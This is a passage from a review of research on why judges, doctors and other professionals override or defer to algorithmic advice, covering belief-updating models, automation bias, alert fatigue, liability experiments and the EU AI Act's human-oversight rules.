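The model assumes that the worker sees the true gain from each override and never makes a harmful one. This is a reasonable starting point for studying scarcity, but it leaves out the errors that make institutions want a limit. A limit would help a bail court only if judges used their overrides in cases where they know better than the algorithm, but the low-skill judges in Angelova and colleagues' study gave weight to out-of-state addresses and missing telephone numbers. Nobody in St. Louis had a fixed allowance of overrides, so whether such a limit improves decisions is still untested there.

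## Why do people reject good advice and accept bad advice?

An institution can ban overrides, limit them or train the people who make them, but which of these will help depends on why its staff reject good advice. The remedy for following bad advice also depends on the cause. Researchers have proposed several causes, some of which produce both errors. One is fear of blame, which the next section covers.

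### What the decision-maker knows and wants

Private information, meaning facts the algorithm lacks, is the best reason to override its recommendation. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where academic advisers work with an algorithm's help, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) estimated that advisers plausibly relied on such facts in about two-thirds of their interventions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites this trial alongside a study of the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County. In that study, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, and that the workers' decisions narrowed it to 9%. The workers may have had information about the families that the algorithm lacked, or they may have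 put more weight on equal treatment, and the gap alone does not show which.

Caring about different things is a separate cause. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, write the rule for a yes-or-no diagnosis as follows. A doctor who puts the probability of disease at p should treat the patient if

p / (1 − p) > c_FP / c_FN,

where c_FP is the cost of treating a healthy person and c_FN is the cost of missing the disease. If she thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, she treats whenever p is above 10%. A colleague who thinks it is four times as bad waits until p is above 20%. They will disagree about a patient at 15% even though they agree on the facts, and any recommendation will look wrong to one of them.

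Goals can also differ for less admirable reasons. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report a suggestion by Sun and colleagues (2022) that some of Alibaba's warehouse workers chose larger boxes than the algorithm recommended to save themselves packing effort, at the company's expense. They also cite a pricing study in which Caro and de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found that managers departed from recommended prices in ways consistent with focusing more on inventory and sales than on revenue. The researchers then tried two interventions to draw the managers' attention to revenue. This is a sensible way to test the cause because it changes only what the managers focus on, not the information they have.

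### Radiologists and an X-ray algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues studied whether radiologists have useful information that an AI lacks, and whether they combine it well with the AI's predictions. They recruited 227 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely, and asked them to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays and performed about as well as board-certified radiologists. For each patient, it estimated the probability of each of several chest conditions.

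The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's reason for ordering the scan, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI never had the history, which is hard to collect for training because of privacy law and logistics.

The researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In one, radiologists worked through all four experimental conditions in random order, with different patients each time. In another, they assessed each patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to forget their earlier answers. In the last, they assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it. In the last two versions, the same radiologist therefore judged the same patient with and without advice. To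 score the answers, the researchers combined the opinions of five specialists in chest radiology, each with at least ten years' experience. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the scores measure agreement with experts, but the results held up when the standard was constructed in other ways.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the probabilities they reported moved towards those predictions. Showing them the clinical history did improve it. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologists were unsure and did harm when they were confident.

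The harm is the puzzling part. A person who uses information correctly can't do worse on average by having more of it, since she can always disregard what adds nothing. Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of belief updating based on work by the economist David Grether. In simplified form:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = log(odds from her own reading) + b × log(LR)

The odds of disease are p / (1 − p). LR, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as often the AI makes this prediction for patients with the disease as for patients without it, among patients whom the radiologist would read the same way. If she updates correctly, b = 1. The paper calls b below 1 automation neglect, because she gives the AI too little weight, and b above 1 automation bias, because she gives it too much.

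Automation neglect can't explain the harm. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight moves towards the right answer but stops short. If this partial move changes her decision, the full move would have changed it too, so the AI only changes her mind in the right direction.

The harm comes from a second mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The radiologist treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading, although both come partly from the same X-ray. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have a condition, the radiologist puts this patient at 20%, and the AI's estimate is 15%. She takes 15% as further evidence of disease because it is above average, and raises her estimate to about 28%. But if the AI's estimate is usually about 20% for patients she puts at 20%, then 15% is lower than expected, and she should lower her estimate.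 If she orders a follow-up scan for anyone above 25%, she now orders one that she would rightly have skipped without the AI. Giving the AI only half weight would still wrongly raise her estimate, to about 24%.

In the model that best fits the data, radiologists make both mistakes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports evidence of automation neglect, from an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that this was bad reasoning, because the same pattern would appear if the radiologists reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how accurate the AI was or how it worked. Better information about the AI could correct a mistaken idea but might do little for faulty reasoning.

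Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, given how these radiologists behaved, a hospital would do best to send most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, many more patients would benefit from having both a radiologist and the AI.

### Aversion to algorithms, or faith in oneself

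The best-known explanation for rejecting good advice is algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. People seem to forgive a human forecaster's errors more readily than a machine's.

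Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) appear to have found the opposite. Lee and colleagues cite their work for the finding that lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite it for the finding that people, and experts especially, preferred their own judgment to advice from either source. These findings are compatible, because someone can trust an algorithm more than another person and still trust her own judgment most.

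In high-stakes work, decision-makers usually choose between the system's advice and their own judgment, so a high override rate may reflect overconfidence more than dislike of machines. Researchers could separate the two by presenting the same advice to some people as a colleague's opinion and to others as a computer's. People who dislike machines will discount only the computer's advice, whereas overconfident people will discount both. People may also reject advice because they want control. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly.

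Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, found signs of overconfidence in an experiment with 400 employed South Koreans who had workplace pensions. Participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could then revise their own. Each randomly received either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one from GPT-4o, without knowing which model had produced it. A bonus of up to 30,000 won depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

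The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of the gap between the recommendations. Of the 400 participants, 81% changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the advice, on average about halfway. A short written rationale had no detectable effect, although the estimates do not rule out a modest one.

The researchers also measured the distance between each participant's portfolio and the recommendation, treating the eleven percentages as coordinates. The average distance fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Participants' final distance depended mostly on their starting distance. Of two otherwise similar participants, one who started 0.10 further from the advice finished about 0.09 further away. People closed roughly the same distance wherever they started, so those who disagreed most with the advice closed the smallest share of the gap. A single adherence level doesn't describe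 this behaviour, because it would mean that everyone closed the same share of their gap.

After deciding, 27% of participants said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who were wrong about this moved about 14% of the way to the AI's portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. They revised their portfolios about as much as other participants, but less of the change was in the recommended direction. Some of them may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

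The experiment measures how much the advice influenced people, but provides little evidence about whether they should have followed it more closely. The recommendations conflicted, and the right amount of risk depends on the person. Which recommendation people received affected how much risk they took, but made no detectable difference to their return relative to that risk.

### Splitting the difference

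People often move part of the way towards advice. Choi and colleagues cite experiments by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) in which people combined their own forecast with an algorithm's. They gave the algorithm nearly the same weight regardless of how informative it was compared with their own knowledge.

Someone who always gives advice the same partial weight will rely too little on good advice and too much on bad advice. Suppose a shop manager always sets her sales forecast halfway between her own estimate and an algorithm's. In an ordinary week, she estimates 100 sales, the algorithm predicts 200, and the shop sells 200. Her forecast of 150 is too low because she gave good advice too little weight. The next week there is a street festival that isn't in the algorithm's data. She estimates 300 sales, the algorithm predicts 200, and the shop sells 300. Her forecast of 250 is too low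 because she gave bad advice too much weight. An analyst who saw only one of these weeks would conclude that she distrusts algorithms if it was the first, or that she trusts them too much if it was the second.

To do better, she would have to work out for each forecast whether she knows something the algorithm doesn't. This takes effort and requires some idea of how good the algorithm is.

### Why a doctor may never find out that the machine is better

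*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows that even a perfectly rational decision-maker may fail to learn how good an algorithm is from its results. In the paper's model, a machine advises on a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to take a biopsy, and a decision-maker may overrule it. Because the stakes are high, she concentrates on making the best choice for the current patient. She learns whether the machine was right only if she acts, because without a biopsy nobody examines the tissue.

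A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can stop her learning whether the machine is better than she is. A doctor biopsies the 150 of her 1,000 patients whom she suspects of having cancer, and finds 70 cancers. The machine flags 100 of the other 850. Of those 100, 25 have cancer if the machine is better than she is, but only 5 if it is worse. Suppose the machine would perform equally well on the 150 biopsied patients in either case.

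She takes a biopsy whenever she puts the chance of cancer at 20% or more. At first she thinks it equally likely that the machine is better or worse than she is. For a patient she would clear but the machine has flagged, she therefore puts the chance of cancer at

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 5% = 15%,

which is too low for a biopsy. So she overrules the machine, and she is right to, given what she knows.

Now consider what she learns. de Véricourt and Gurkan track the decision-maker's belief b that the machine is better through its log-odds, log(b / (1 − b)). Each outcome she observes adds the logarithm of

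P(outcome if the machine is better) / P(outcome if it is worse).

This ratio is 1 for the patients she biopsies, so each result adds zero. She could learn only from the patients she has sent home. After 10,000 patients, she will still think the machine is equally likely to be better or worse. If it is better, she will have missed about 250 cancers that it flagged.

The doctor would biopsy the flagged patients if she were at least 75% sure that the machine was better. If she starts at 80%, she biopsies them at first, but each benign result multiplies her odds that the machine is better by 0.75 / 0.95, and two in a row bring her down to about 71%. She then overrules every such flag and gets no further evidence. Even if the machine is better, her first two biopsies of flagged patients will both be benign 56% of the time.

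In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the decision-maker can keep overruling the machine indefinitely without learning its true performance. Even a fair-minded doctor could do this, so persistent overriding does not prove algorithm aversion, as ESMT Berlin (2023), the researchers' business school, points out.

The argument assumes that the doctor never gets the missing information another way. In practice, some missed cancers are diagnosed later, though often by a different doctor. A hospital could also test the machine on old cases with known outcomes, or pool results from doctors who overrule it at different rates. The doctor could take a few biopsies just to find out, but she would be putting those patients through a procedure to benefit later ones.

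Decision-makers change their behaviour with experience in some settings. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists at a hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first and 12% by the second year. Unlike the doctor in the biopsy example, a radiologist can look at the flagged scan again straight away, so she gets some evidence about each flag even when she rejects it. But the fall in rejections doesn't show that the radiologists learned, because either growing trust or growing carelessness would also reduce rejections.

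### Effort and alert fatigue

Working out whether the AI or the human is right takes time that could be spent on other work. A doctor who sees an alert has to decide whether to look into it. If p is the chance that the alert is right, G the benefit of acting on a correct alert, and c the value of the time spent checking, she should check when p × G > c. With c = 1 and G = 5, she should check only if p is above 20%.

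Alert fatigue sets in when a system shows so many unhelpful alerts that people stop considering each one. The doctors whom Nanji, Slight and colleagues studied seem to be an example, since they overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often. Under the rule above, the kidney alerts deserved a check and most of the allergy alerts did not. The doctors seem to have overridden kidney alerts out of a habit that only the allergy alerts justified, although they may also have had specific reasons for continuing drugs in patients with kidney disease.

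People tend to do whatever takes the least effort, so the design of the software helps determine which error they make. Tired people will dismiss good alerts if it takes only one click, and accept bad doses if the system fills in the recommended dose and requires a written reason for changing it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite Ibanez and colleagues (2018), who found that doctors depart from the order they should follow to group similar tasks together. This saves the effort of switching, but may make them less productive in the long run.

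### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Lee and colleagues review research in which people miss a system's errors even when they have the information to catch them. Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people supervising an automated system were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

The clearest way to test for automation bias is to plant errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic accuracy,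 compared with about 85% for those who received the unaltered recommendations. Since no group worked without advice, the trial doesn't show whether the flawed advice made doctors less accurate than they would have been on their own.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a language model's good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. Their median score on written cases was 76%, against 74% for the other doctors, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Part of that gap may come from prompting, since the researchers wrote the prompt when GPT-4 worked alone, while the doctors wrote their own. Together, the two trials suggest that doctors can be influenced by a model's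 errors without gaining much from its strengths.

Some people accept bad advice because they haven't looked closely enough at the case to form their own view. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) tested two remedies with 180 people recruited online. Some participants saw information about the task that the recommender had used, and others saw a one-sentence explanation of its recommendation. Both groups agreed with the recommender's final suggestions about equally often, but those who saw the task information over-relied on it less and were better at identifying when it was wrong. Facts about the case give people a way to check a recommendation, whereas an explanation can make a wrong one more convincing. This evidence is limited because the data for the task-information group came from earlier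 experiments and the participants were not professionals.

Professionals making real decisions don't always defer to AI advice. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. Giving officers deliberately worse scores for some applicants would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models that were about equally accurate and randomly chose which one's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73%). Because the choice was random, comparing applicants shown with the higher of their two scores to those shown with the lower one reveals how much the score influenced the decision.

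Getting the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of that size would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment is good evidence against officers simply following the score, but it does not rule out a modest influence that would matter to individual applicants.

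Higher-scoring applicants were more likely to be admitted whichever model's score the officers saw. This doesn't show that the scores influenced anyone, because the models had learned to predict the university's past decisions, so their scores would have matched many new decisions even if officers had ignored them. The university also presented the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention and did not recommend admitting or rejecting anyone. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the results would look the same whether officers gave the scores little weight or used them but ignored small differences.

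### Telling the causes apart

The same override can come from any of several causes, but each cause predicts a different pattern across many decisions.

| Cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Private information | Overrides turn out better than the advice. They become rarer when the system receives the missing facts. |
| Different goals | The decision-maker and the system agree on the probabilities but choose different actions. Overrides mostly go in one direction. |
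| Algorithm aversion | People give the same advice less weight when they think a machine produced it, and less still after seeing it make a mistake. |
| Overconfidence | People discount a colleague's advice as much as a machine's. |
| Treating shared evidence as independent | Advice makes some decisions worse, mainly where the system and the person have seen the same evidence. |
| Lack of feedback | Overrides persist in cases where nobody sees the outcome, and change once people see an audit of those cases. |
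| Effort and alert fatigue | Overrides increase with the number of alerts and differ little between useful and useless ones. Changing the number of clicks changes the decision. |
| Automation bias | People follow planted errors in cases they would have judged correctly unaided. |

These patterns look the same in most hospital and court records. The radiologists who came to reject fewer clot warnings, for instance, may have learned that the AI was reliable or may have stopped checking. A hospital could find out by having them reread old scans with known diagnoses, after adding wrong AI flags to some of the scans. Radiologists who had learned when to trust the AI would still reject most of the wrong flags, while those who had stopped checking would accept them. The wrong flags would harm nobody because the patients' diagnoses would already be settled.

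## How does bearing responsibility change the way people use advice?

A doctor or judge who has to answer for a decision may check the advice more carefully, or she may follow it because nobody will blame her for agreeing with the system. Which she does depends largely on what she has to answer for. If she answers equally for every mistake, she has a reason to look harder at each case. But if she gets into more trouble for mistakes made against the system's advice than for other mistakes, she has a reason to follow advice she believes is wrong.

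### A penalty for being wrong against the machine

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess model a decision-maker who receives an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final choice between a safe and a risky option. For a bail judge, jail is the safe option and release is the risky one. Jailing a defendant who would have behaved well costs society c₁, and releasing one who misbehaves costs c₂. The judge cares about these costs, but she also suffers a personal loss, Δ₁ or Δ₂, if she overrides the algorithm and is wrong.

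| Algorithm recommends | Judge chooses | Her loss if he would behave | Her loss if he would misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | Jail | c₁ | 0 |
| Jail | Release | 0 | c₂ + Δ₂ |
| Release | Jail | c₁ + Δ₁ | 0 |
| Release | Release | 0 | c₂ |

Let p be the chance that the defendant would misbehave, as the judge sees it after considering everything, including the recommendation. Without personal penalties, the rule is the same as the one for treating a patient in the previous section. She should release him if the expected cost of doing so, p × c₂, is no larger than that of jailing him, (1 − p) × c₁, which rearranges to

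p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If the algorithm recommends jail, c₂ becomes c₂ + Δ₂ and her threshold falls to c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂). If it recommends release, c₁ becomes c₁ + Δ₁ and her threshold rises to (c₁ + Δ₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that society loses 1 when a judge jails a defendant who would not have committed a crime (c₁) and 4 when she releases one who does (c₂), so she should release anyone whose risk is 20% or less. The algorithm recommends jail for a defendant whose risk she puts at 15%. Society's expected loss is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 if she releases him and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 if she jails him, so she should release him. But if he commits a crime after she overrules the algorithm, she expects a newspaper story and an awkward meeting with the chief judge, which add 5 to her own loss. Her expected loss from releasing him is now 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, so she jails him. When the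 algorithm recommends jail, her threshold for release falls from 20% to 10%.

A good recommendation should change p because it contains information about the defendant, whereas the penalty changes the threshold without adding any such information. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties make people follow recommendations more often and make the results worse for society, because the decision-maker stops acting on some of her private information. If the penalties are large and the algorithm has much less information than she does, she may do better without a recommendation.

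They suggest that the penalty comes from institutions and from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. A doctor who harms a patient has to show that she kept to accepted practice, and a manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the software recommended the candidate. Institutional penalties are lopsided because a crime by a released defendant is visible, while nobody learns that a jailed defendant would have behaved. Under loss aversion, a judge who compares each result with what she would have got by following the advice, and counts losses λ times as heavily as gains, behaves as if Δ₁ = (λ − 1)c₁ and Δ₂ = (λ − 1)c₂. With λ = 2 and the costs above, she releases people with risks up to 33% when the algorithm recommends release but only up to 11% when it recommends jail.

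A court could tell whether judges' deference comes from the institution or from loss aversion by looking at which recommendations they defer to. If it comes from the institution, judges will defer mainly to recommendations to jail, and the court can reduce this deference by changing what it reviews. If it comes from loss aversion, they will defer to recommendations both to jail and to release, and new review rules will do little.

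McLaughlin and Spiess advise that if people are afraid to override a particular recommendation, designers should have the algorithm make it less often. For example, if judges fear releasing someone against advice, the algorithm should recommend release in some borderline cases where it would otherwise recommend jail. They prove this for small penalties and under some technical assumptions. They also consider withholding the recommendation in uncertain cases.

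The direction of this advice is sound, but the gain can be tiny. In the paper's main example, the judge and the algorithm each see a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the numbers add up to 1 or more. With the costs above, the average loss to society is 0.400 if the judge decides alone. If she gets a recommendation and feels no penalty, the algorithm should recommend jail whenever its number is above 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.200. An algorithm deciding alone would jail above 0.2, but a judge who can add her own information learns more from advice that divides the cases evenly. A penalty of 5 raises the loss to 0.2063. Moving the cutoff to its new best value, about 0.515, lowers the loss only to 0.2061, since the judge still faces the penalty in nearly all the same cases. Here the court would gain far more by removing the penalty than by retuning the algorithm.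 Even an unlimited penalty would raise the loss only to 0.225, still far below the 0.400 when the judge has no recommendation.

The argument also assumes that the judge and the designer agree on c₁ and c₂. If a judge is too ready to jail people, a penalty for overriding recommendations to release could improve her decisions. In the bail courts described earlier, harsh overrides seemed to do more harm than lenient ones.

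The model predicts that people will follow advice more often with the penalty than without it, though they may still follow it rarely. It is therefore compatible with the frequent overrides that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found in their review of judges, although these overrides suggest that most judges don't expect much trouble for overriding. Judges facing a competitive election have more to fear, so the model would predict that they follow more recommendations to detain just before the vote, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found.

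### An employer that penalised departures

An employer can also penalize every departure from advice, even those that turn out well. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this as a variant of their model. If the judge always incurs a penalty d for overriding a recommendation to jail, she releases the defendant only if p ≤ (c₁ − d) / (c₁ + c₂). If d exceeds c₁, she jails him even if she is certain he would behave.

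naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, managed nursing-home rehabilitation for older patients. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long each patient would need to stay. Ross and Herman (2023), in *UnitedHealth Pushed Employees to Follow an Algorithm to Cut Off Medicare Patients' Rehab Care*, an investigation for the health news outlet STAT, reported that managers set a target of keeping stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimates, then tightened it to 1% in 2023. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and that it did not base coverage decisions on it.

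According to STAT, an employee who thought a frail patient needed another week had to weigh that against her own job. If so, a close match between actual and predicted stays would be little evidence that the predictions were good, because the target would have produced the match.

### Whom jurors blame

Few lawsuits over advice from medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and in every version the treatment harms her. Participants rated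 from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with a higher rating meaning less blame.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and added German adults and German doctors. American jurors choose between experts hired by the two sides, whereas German courts appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the case. The doctors' ratings may therefore be a better guide to German court decisions than those of the other German adults.

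| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 ratings, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points regardless of the dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points regardless of the AI's advice. The traditional test in American malpractice law is whether a doctor did what other doctors customarily do, but these participants gave nearly twice as much weight to whether the doctor followed the AI. They rated a doctor who followed advice that turned out badly higher than one who gave the same dose against the AI's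 advice.

Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication. The pattern recurred, but the effect of agreeing with the AI shrank to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size, and the effect of giving the standard dose shrank to 0.29. Attitudes to AI may have changed in three years, or the two groups of participants may have differed in some other way. German doctors were more lenient than either public sample and rated the nonstandard dose as highly as the standard one when the AI advised it. (The paper prints one of their ratings as 60.07, but its confidence intervals imply 6.07.) Only 248 doctors from four academic hospitals took part, so most of the differences between their ratings could be due to chance.

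These experiments partly responded to a legal argument that malpractice law would stop doctors from following nonstandard AI advice, because courts favour standard care. In both American samples, doctors who accepted nonstandard advice were rated at least as highly as those who rejected it. The law seems to encourage doctors to follow standard advice, since rejecting it puts them at legal risk.

The participants gave ratings rather than verdicts, and all of them knew that the treatment had gone wrong. Before treatment, a doctor has to estimate her risk of liability by multiplying the chance of harm by the chance that a jury would blame her for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jury would find her liable 75% of the time if she caused harm by overriding the AI and 50% of the time if she caused it by following the AI. Overriding would then reduce her risk of liability only if it cut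 the chance of harm by more than a third. If it cut that chance by a quarter, it would be better for the patient but would increase the doctor's risk of liability.

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge two invented lawsuits, one against a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain and one against a radiologist who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly varied what participants read about an AI system, but the radiologist in the brain case made the same mistake in every version.

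| What jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI hurt the radiologist by about 19 percentage points, while sharing the AI's mistake helped her by only about 6. In the model above, this is evidence that Δ₂ exists. If a radiologist feared only a lawsuit from missing a bleed, a flag from the AI would raise her expected loss by about a third (75/56). With the losses from the bail example, she would then treat a scan as abnormal when she put the chance of bleeding at 16% or more, instead of 20%. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that this harms patients through unnecessary follow-up tests and the anxiety they bring.

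Telling jurors the AI's error rates made them less likely to find against the radiologist, and so did having her read the scan before seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment by some of the same researchers, with 282 participants and the same brain case. In every version, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist called it normal. When she read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) decided she had failed in her duty of care. When she read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so. That is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when the story did not mention AI.

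Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient, though the counts give 41%. A second reading takes time, but it gives a hospital a record of the radiologist's unaided decision. AJMC (2026), a health-care news service, points out that nobody has yet tested whether a second reading protects a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

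These studies measure how people assign blame, but none shows that doctors change their decisions to avoid it. Radiologists do worry about blame. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also cites a European survey in which 41% expected radiologists to take legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

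### Answering for accuracy

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had participants perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions.

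Professional pilots responded differently. In an earlier experiment, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers could not assign that feeling at random, and careful pilots may be more likely to report it. Professional pilots also know already that they answer for the flight, so the researchers' instructions may have added little.

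If an institution doubles the penalty for every mistake, c₁ and c₂ both double and the threshold c₁ / (c₁ + c₂) stays the same. But people have more reason to check the advice, because preventing a mistake avoids twice the penalty. A penalty only for mistaken overrides moves the threshold and gives people no extra reason to check advice they intend to follow. Courts and hospitals will find it hard to penalize every mistake equally, because some never come to light.

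### How much of the decision is hers?

A person can answer for a decision that she barely influenced. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, distinguish role responsibility, the duties that an institution assigns to someone, from causal responsibility, her actual contribution to the result. They measure causal responsibility with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. A choice that always comes out the same way has an entropy of 0, and a yes-or-no choice that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1. The person's share of the responsibility is

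H(X | Y) / H(X),

where H(X) is the entropy of her choices and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains for somebody who knows the system's output. If the output perfectly predicts what she will do, her share is 0. If it doesn't help to predict her choices at all, her share is 1.

Suppose an alarm sounds in half of all cases, and an operator acts in 90% of the cases with an alarm and 10% of those without. The entropy of her actions, H(X), is 1 bit, and their entropy given the alarm, H(X | Y), is about 0.47 bits, so her share of the responsibility is 47%. If she followed the alarm system 99% of the time, both when it sounded and when it didn't, her share would be 8%.

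Douer and Meyer also calculate the share of responsibility that an ideal user would have, who knows exactly how good she and the system are. She sees a reading that tends to be higher when there is a real problem, and she acts when it passes a cutoff. She lowers the cutoff after an alarm, because a problem is then more likely, and raises it when there is no alarm. The better the system, the further apart the two cutoffs should be, and the smaller her share.

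In two laboratory experiments, people classified items with the help of systems of different quality. The ideal user's share predicted well both participants' measured share and how much they felt they had contributed. In one condition, though, their measured share was 85%, compared with a predicted 73%. If alarms and actions were evenly split, this would mean that participants went against the system in about 28% of cases instead of 20%. Douer and Meyer found this kind of bias only when people who were poor at the task worked with a much better system and relied on it too little.

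A serious weakness of the measure is that it counts any departure from the system as a contribution, so an operator who ignores the alarm and flips a coin has a share of 100%. It also gives a low share to people who agree with the system for their own reasons, such as Doctor A from the first section, whose mind the software never changed. A low share is therefore weak evidence that she has stopped thinking, though Douer and Meyer could fairly reply that they mean to measure her unique contribution, and that a hospital that automated her decisions would notice little difference.

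### What the law asks

Traditional medical law places liability on the clinician, according to the review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*. It is unclear how courts will divide responsibility when an AI system contributed to the error. Newer rules mostly put duties on the organisations that build and use the systems.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither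 article sets out when an overseer should override the system, and neither applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

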